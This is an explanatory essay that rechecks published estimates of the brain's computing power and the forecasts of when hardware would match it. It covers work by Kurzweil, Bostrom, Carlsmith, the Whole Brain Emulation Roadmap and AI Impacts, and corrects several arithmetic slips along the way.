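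The brain's energy use provides a separate check on these firing rates. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how much energy each spike uses and estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. When he chose inputs that all lowered the energy per spike, the average rose only to 0.94. By his figures, 1.8 spikes per second from every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Bostrom's rate is over seven times that last figure, and Kurzweil's is fifteen times. AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence into a best guess of 0.1 to 2 per second, and Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1.

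Rerunning the products with 86 billion neurons, 0.1 to 2 signals per second and each author's own synapse count gives:

| Estimate | As published | With measured values |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 9 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil 2005, 1,000 calculations per signal | 10^19 | 9 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^17 |
| Bostrom, five operations per signal | 10^17 | 2 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 |
| Bostrom, one operation per signal | 5 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^13 to 9 × 10^14 |

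Correcting Kurzweil's 1999 estimate lowers it by a factor of at least 100, to a range whose top is close to Moravec's figure. The corrected range is ten times higher if neurons average 10,000 synapses.

One defence of the old rates is that many simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals, so the amount of computation depends on the length of the interval, however rarely the neurons fire. The correction assumes instead that a computer does no work for a synapse while no signal is arriving. Bostrom partly adopted the fixed-interval reading in a footnote that equated 100 signals per second with a time resolution of ten milliseconds. Kurzweil's 200 would similarly mean an update every five milliseconds. At the one-millisecond steps common in neuroscience, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, more than either author allowed. But an idle synapse whose strength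 is not changing requires no computation, and programs that compute only when a spike arrives already exist. Carlsmith reasonably treats updates to such synapses as an engineering inefficiency, not as work the brain does.

### How many operations a signal or a neuron needs

Assuming a lower firing rate reduces the estimate, but assuming a more complicated neuron would increase it. The engineer Sarpeshkar objects to counting a signal as a single addition, because its effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. He counts 40 FLOPs per signal to reproduce that curve. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOPs per signal as a high-end figure.

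Kurzweil's and Bostrom's products have no term for computing whether a neuron fires, which a program may have to do every millisecond or more often. Simple models of this step require 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, requires about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 in total. In these models, the neurons can require as much computation as the synapses or more, even though synapses are thousands of times more numerous.

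Dendrites are the largest uncertainty. They can generate their own spikes, and in one set of recordings from living animals they spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. Dettmers (2015) argued that a single neuron works much like a convolutional network, a type of artificial network used to recognise images. He estimated the brain's total at about 10^21 FLOP/s and concluded that a technological singularity this century was unlikely.

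Beniaguev and colleagues tested the comparison in 2020 by training artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, how a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron responds to random inputs. Only a network seven layers deep succeeded. By Carlsmith's calculation, running that network requires 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so a brain of such neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules on the dendrites whose response to a signal depends on the local voltage. When the researchers removed the receptors' effect, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

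This result shows that a cortical neuron can respond to its inputs in complex ways, but it is weak evidence that a brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s. Nobody had shown that the network was the smallest that would work, and in 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with a model that had fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters instead of millions. If each parameter takes about two operations per millisecond, the total for the brain falls to around 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A model may not need to match the exact timing of every spike, since the brain may not depend on it. Carlsmith also points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work, so the computation needed to predict a system can exceed the computation the system can do.

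Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that dendrites add little computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like function that takes ten FLOPs, it uses 1,010 FLOPs in total. If the inputs are instead split among ten branches, each of which applies its own function before passing on its result, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron cannot have more of these functions than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold.

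The limit holds only if the program processes every input at every step. At one signal per second per synapse, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one signal per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. A hundred branches that each apply a ten-FLOP function every millisecond would need 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 1,000 per signal. That happens to equal Kurzweil's allowance of 1,000 calculations per signal, so his 2005 product, once corrected for firing rates, is a fair estimate for a brain whose dendrites do this much computation.

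### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith's 2020 reassessment keeps the multiplicative form. His synapse counts and firing rates give 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second, and he allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each:

10^13 to 10^15 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

He finds it plausible that the same range also covers firing decisions and learning. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent.

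Carlsmith's estimates are the judgements of one careful person, who trained as a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards lower figures. Neuroscientists also have no complete working model of even a simple nervous system against which to test such estimates. They have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Later authors have mostly reused his figure instead of recalculating it, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* did in 2026. Kurzweil's newest figure, 10^14, is within Carlsmith's range, and Bostrom's 10^17 is at its upper edge.

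### Bostrom's dates for supercomputers

Bostrom started from the fastest computer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. He expected the best supercomputers to reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and his upper estimate between 2015 and 2024. The later dates fit the unrounded product:

log₂(2.5 × 10^17 ÷ 1.5 × 10^12) = 17.3 doublings, or 17 to 26 years

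Both forecasts came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s in the first half of 2005, according to the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard benchmark. The American machine Summit passed 10^17 in June 2018, and Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10^17 in June 2020.

Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines this fast, but they got them sooner. By 2020 OpenAI had a cluster of 10,000 graphics chips, which would provide 10^18 FLOP/s if each chip ran at the speed of a V100.

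Bostrom's expectations about software were less accurate. He made what he called a wild guess that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to copy them. AI instead advanced mainly through backpropagation, which trains neural networks by working backwards from their errors. Bostrom had written that backpropagation scaled poorly beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train the largest models.

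In 2008 Bostrom clarified that his paper presented the case for superintelligence in the first third of the 21st century, and that there was also a case against it. Overall, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.

### Kurzweil's $1,000 machine

Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was also accurate. He expected them to reach 10^16 operations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in November 2011.

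The computing power that $1,000 could buy grew more slowly than Kurzweil projected. In 2005 a personal computer performed a little over 10^9 cps, and his chart showed $1,000 buying 10^16 cps by 2025. He moved the date up to about 2020 because specialised chips might give a thousand times more computing per dollar, and because networks could draw on idle computers. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, which uses Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the 10^16 cps, even with specialised chips included.

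With Kurzweil's lower brain estimate of 10^14, the same hardware would have matched a brain in about 2023. The prediction would then have been about three years too early instead of clearly wrong, but the lower estimate also leaves less room for error about the brain.

Kurzweil argues in the 2005 book that such errors hardly matter, because a thousandfold underestimate would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. The Singularity is his name for a vast expansion of human intelligence through merging with machines. An eight-year delay implies that computing power doubles every nine or ten months, and faster later. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports a slower pace. By 2023 a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. At a thousandfold every eight years, the gain would have been more than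 five millionfold.

| Error in the brain estimate | Delay according to Kurzweil in 2005 | Delay at one doubling per 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 13 years |
| 1 million | 15 years | 27 years |
| 1 billion | 21 years | 40 years |

The slower pace has a larger effect on his 2045 date for the Singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 cps each total 10^26 cps. Kurzweil expected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps and the world would spend $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's new hardware would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined.

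If $1,000 bought 10^14 cps in 2023 and the amount doubles every sixteen months, it will buy about 10^19 in 2045. A year's spending would then add 10^28 cps, which is a hundred times the capacity of all human brains by Kurzweil's 2005 estimate and 10,000 times by his 2024 estimate. Even that may be optimistic, since *Halfway to the Singularity* considers 10^15 to 10^16 per $1,000 much more likely. AI Impacts also questions the threshold, because Kurzweil expects machines to equal all human brains in the early 2030s but does not explain why the great disruption should wait for a factor of a billion.

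## The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap and the AI Impacts compilations

Kurzweil's and Bostrom's estimates depended heavily on how much of a neuron's behaviour each chose to count. In their 2008 Roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom left that choice open. They listed eleven levels of detail at which software might copy a brain, estimated the computing power needed for most of them and forecast when it would be affordable. AI Impacts later compiled these estimates with others and added one based on how many messages neurons exchange.

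### Eleven levels of emulation

The Roadmap distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal steps that cause them. An emulation need not copy everything. For example, a program that emulates an old computer copies what the processor and memory do with each bit, but not the currents in the circuits.

The levels come from a hierarchy that John Fiala presented at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Each level from 5 to 10 keeps the contents of the one before and adds finer detail.

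| Level | What the model tracks | Entities | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, as in classic AI | 100 to 1,000? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | Brain regions and their links | 10^7 | ? | ? | ? |
| 3 | Average activity of neuron populations | 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons | 10^15 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Electrophysiology: voltages and currents along each neuron | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
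| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Positions of complexes within the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum states | 10^26 atoms or fewer | ? | ? | ? |

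Further down the table, a modeller needs more computing power but less understanding. The basic mechanics of molecules is well known, but nobody can yet write a program that performs the functions of a whole brain region.

### When a level is detailed enough

A level of detail is sufficient if finer events affect the brain's behaviour only through quantities the model already tracks. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. For example, a physicist can predict how a laser beam grows and decays without following each atom's complicated interactions with light. Turbulent fluids lack this separation because small movements keep altering large ones, so predicting the large movements requires tracking the small ones too.

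In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapse, where a model could use a simple rule for signal strength instead of simulating the underlying chemistry. It might also occur at a lower level, where a model could track the concentration of a substance instead of its individual molecules. If there is no separation at any level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decision, so very small disturbances sometimes change behaviour. Scale separation may still hold, because the brain works despite its own noise, and an emulation may only need to keep its errors below that noise. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed running the same model at several resolutions to find where extra detail stops mattering. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still lists the necessary level of detail as an unresolved question.

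Participants in an informal poll at the Oxford workshop generally favoured levels 4 to 6, though two were more optimistic about coarser models and two thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. The poll is weak evidence because the Roadmap thanks only thirteen participants, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are probably more hopeful about it than most neuroscientists.

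### Checking the arithmetic

Sandberg and Bostrom calculate each requirement by multiplying three inputs:

FLOP/s = entities × FLOPs to update one entity × updates per second

For neuron populations this is 10^13 × 1 × 100 = 10^15. The row for spiking networks contains a slip, because its inputs give ten times the printed figure:

10^15 connections × 10 FLOPs × 1,000 updates per second = 10^19

Assuming 10^14 connections would give the printed figure of 10^18. Since 10^14 is at the low end of the usual range for the number of synapses in the brain, the printed figure is still defensible.

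The electrophysiology estimate depends on how one reads the row. The row divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments, short stretches of membrane that a modeller treats as uniform. At the stated 1,000 FLOPs per compartment per millisecond, the total is 10^21 FLOPs per second. Sandberg and Bostrom got 10^22 by counting 1,000 FLOPs per compartment for each of 10,000 updates per second. At the finer levels they count FLOPs separately for every variable, and each compartment has ten variables, so the same rule would give 10^23 here.

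These discrepancies are small compared with the differences between levels of emulation. The estimates for the three levels that the workshop favoured range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a factor of ten million.

### The million-dollar machine

The Roadmap gives two dates for when $1 million will buy enough computing power at each level. One extrapolates from ordinary computers, whose speed per dollar was growing tenfold every 6.4 years. The other extrapolates from supercomputers, which improved tenfold every 3.7 years because builders kept adding processors. The trends diverge, so the gap between the dates is wider for levels that need more computing power.

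The supercomputer dates also contain an error. Sandberg and Bostrom started from Roadrunner, a machine that cost about $100 million in 2008 and performed about 10^15 FLOP/s. At that price, $1 million would have bought 10^13 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million takes five tenfold improvements, or 18.5 years, which gives 2026. The printed date of 2019 is correct only for a $100 million machine, and the other dates in the column have the same error.

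| Level | FLOP/s | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, corrected to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, neuron populations | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4, spiking networks | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6, metabolites | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

In 2019, $1 million could not buy 10^18 FLOP/s. At 2020 prices, it would have bought 100 V100 chips, or 10^16 FLOP/s. The 2019 date is more accurate for $100 million, which would have bought 10,000 V100s, nominally 10^18 FLOP/s, but only about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s at the Fugaku supercomputer's price per FLOP/s.

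In 2026, $1 million buys about 1,000 RTX 5080 cards at list price, not counting the computers to hold them. Together the cards perform 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic or 1.1 × 10^17 in 16-bit. The corrected supercomputer forecast was therefore too high by a factor of roughly ten to twenty. The forecast from ordinary computers, which implies about 2 × 10^15 for 2026, was too low by a similar factor.

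Graphics chips account for much of the second error. Sandberg and Bostrom saw this possibility, and in a footnote they mention a debate over whether such chips already cost 20 cents per billion FLOP/s. At that price, $1 million would have bought 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. The RTX 5080 costs a little under 2 cents per billion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, an elevenfold improvement in eighteen years. Most of the gain over the Roadmap's slower forecast came from switching to a different kind of chip, not from faster progress afterwards.

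The electrophysiology dates are still in the future, but they depend on more than steady progress. The Roadmap cites a 2004 study that expected heat to limit existing chip technology somewhere between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s, so a machine for level 5 would probably need a different technology.

### Compute figures from 2025

Newer estimates for detailed models are much lower than the Roadmap's. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online summary of the 2025 report, puts a human-scale emulation at about 10^19 FLOP/s, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. A mouse brain would need 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

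The human figure corresponds to the more detailed of two models in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. It divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and its synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay, breaks down the total from the report's data:

- 8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s = 3 × 10^17
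- 1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 8 × 10^4 FLOP/s = 1.4 × 10^19

Synapses account for 98 percent of the computation. The total is about 700 times lower than the Roadmap's figure for electrophysiology, mainly because the newer model has five compartments per neuron, compared with the Roadmap's 10,000. No experiment has shown that five are enough. The model also omits the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so such an emulation could not form new memories.

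Most of the synaptic computation may be unnecessary, because the model updates every synapse 10,000 times per second whether or not a signal arrives. The essay estimates that a program that used about 100 FLOPs per signal, and none in between, would reduce the total to about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Its author wrote the appendix containing this calculation largely with an AI model, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The main uncertainty is how much speed a machine with thousands of chips would lose passing signals between them.

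Memory then becomes the tighter limit. Allowing for learning, the essay estimates that holding the state of every synapse would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would rent for $20,000 to $80,000 per hour. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected memory to be the easier problem. They forecast that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 8 petabytes needed for a spiking network. El Capitan, in a class of supercomputers that typically cost $600 million, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory.

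In 2024 a team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips at about 1/120 of real speed. The team could not copy the wiring of a human brain because nobody has the wiring diagram.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulated 100,000 scenarios, randomly varying the level of emulation required, the budget and the pace of computing, scanning and neuroscience. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56 percent of them and neuroscience in 35 percent. In scenarios where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. Sandberg warned that the inputs were largely personal guesses, and using different data on computer prices raised the share of scenarios in which hardware never became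 good enough from 20 to 51 percent. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier is now a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

### The Roadmap's table of earlier estimates

An appendix to the Roadmap lists seventeen earlier estimates of the brain's speed or memory, along with one calculation that has no named source. The speed estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. They measure different things, so an average of them would not be meaningful.

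Moravec's entry is the computing power needed to do the retina's job, scaled up to the whole brain. One of Merkle's two entries, 2 × 10^15, is a limit set by the energy that nerve signals use. Jack Tuszynski got 10^28 by treating each building block of the microtubules inside cells as a bit that can switch within nanoseconds. Freitas's entry is in bits per second and Fiala's is in terabytes per second, so neither is a count of operations.

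The memory column is even more mixed. Thomas Landauer inferred from psychological experiments that a person learns 1.5 × 10^9 bits in a lifetime, while John von Neumann's 10^20 bits would store every nerve impulse in a lifetime. Another entry is 10^8432 bits, which, according to a footnote, is far beyond the physical limit for any material object.

An ordinary average of the speeds would be Tuszynski's figure divided by the number of entries, because the other figures are too small to affect it. Averaging the exponents avoids that problem, but the answer then depends on which authors happen to be in the list.

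Several entries also disagree with their own inputs:

| Entry | As printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, speed of one neuron | 1,000 MIPS | 0.001 MIPS |
| Seitz, whole brain | 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations per second | 2 × 10^16 to 1.6 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, speed | 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, memory | 1.12 × 10^28 bits | 1.12 × 10^17 bits |

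Moravec estimated 1,000 MIPS for the whole retina and a millionth of that for an average brain neuron. Seitz's result is 50 billion neurons times 40 spikes per second, which leaves out the 20,000 synapses per neuron that the entry also lists. The entry calls these synapses "shared", so the recalculated range allows for counting each one once or twice.

The Hodgkin–Huxley entry assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, and 1,200 FLOPs per second for every compartment. It cites Izhikevich (2004), who counted the operations needed to simulate one millisecond, so the 1,200 is almost certainly per millisecond. Correcting the unit makes the total a thousand times larger, which is close to the 10^21 calculated from the Roadmap's stated inputs for electrophysiology.

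The memory for the same model should be 10^15 compartments × 14 bytes × 8 bits per byte, or 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The printed number is too large by a factor of exactly 10^11, as if someone had multiplied by the number of neurons twice. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* repeats the printed number as the upper end of the Roadmap's storage range.

### The AI Impacts list

Many readers know these figures through AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, which reproduces the Roadmap's table and summarises the literature as ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. It also repeats 2019 as the date when $1 million would buy a spiking network. AI Impacts warns that it did not review the entries and that some do not look credible, so the range of sixteen orders of magnitude does not show how uncertain a careful estimate must be.

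One addition is a functional estimate by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who compared several narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks. He concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity". Because Drexler used several tasks, his result depends less on one unusual tissue than Moravec's did, but he still had to judge what share of a brain region's work each program does.

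### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts' own estimate starts from communication, partly because the brain devotes much of its energy and bulk to carrying signals. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* takes its unit, traversed edges per second, from Graph 500, a supercomputer benchmark that generates a huge random network and times how fast a machine can follow its links outward from a starting point. The brain's score is the number of spikes that reach its synapses each second:

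1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The fastest machine in the November 2014 ranking, Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. That was slightly above the low end of the brain's range and about 1/28 of the high end.

The comparison assumes that following a link is equivalent to delivering a spike, and that messages within neurons do not matter. It also assumes that neurons with many synapses fire about as often as those with few. The benchmark's networks have about 32 links per node, while the brain has several thousand per neuron. AI Impacts expects this difference to have little effect, because search time depends mainly on the total number of links. The brain may be easier to handle than a random network if more of its connections are local.

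The AI Impacts estimate multiplies the number of synapses by their firing rate, which is also the core of the multiplicative estimate. An error in either figure would therefore affect both methods equally, although AI Impacts presents its result as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. The units differ, but the AI Impacts range falls almost entirely within Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second.

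To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers and found that they followed 1 to 2 billion links per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s of speed. Dividing by the median, 1.9 billion, gives

0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS → 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s

The accompanying text gives the mean ratio, 1.7 billion, which differs by only about 10 percent. A more serious problem is that the conversion assumes the brain has the same balance of arithmetic and communication as those eight machines. In effect it allows about 500 FLOPs for every spike at a synapse, five times Carlsmith's high-end figure. That allowance is based not on neurons but on how much arithmetic supercomputer builders happened to provide for each link their machines could follow.

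The ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS also changes as hardware develops. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, but the speed of connections between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. If TEPS grew only as fast as connection speed, converting the same TEPS estimate for the brain into FLOP/s would give a figure about a hundred times higher in 2026 than in 2014. The TEPS range is therefore a reasonable estimate of the brain's message traffic, but converting it to FLOP/s adds little evidence about how much the brain computes.

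### Brain-level communication for $100 an hour

In 2015 a billion TEPS cost about $0.26 per hour, so matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour. AI Impacts guessed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years, and asked when the price would fall to $100 per hour, about the cost of a well-paid person. The low estimate needed a 47-fold fall and the high one a 1,700-fold fall:

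4 × log₁₀(47) = 6.7 years, and 4 × log₁₀(1,700) = 12.9 years

The page's summary widens this to seven to fourteen years, or 2022 to 2029.

Cloud providers price chips by the hour, not by TEPS, so a test has to estimate TEPS from arithmetic speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts an H100 at $2 per hour and 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If communication speed had grown as fast as arithmetic speed since 2014, each chip would reach about 127 billion TEPS. Matching the brain's TEPS would then cost about $280 to $10,000 per hour.

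By this rough test, the early end of the forecast has failed, since even the lowest estimate of the brain's TEPS costs nearly three times the target. The price has fallen about seventeenfold in eleven years, while AI Impacts' growth rate implies a 560-fold fall. The true fall is probably smaller than seventeenfold, because communication has improved more slowly than arithmetic. For the high estimate to reach the target price by 2029, the price would have to fall another hundredfold in three years.
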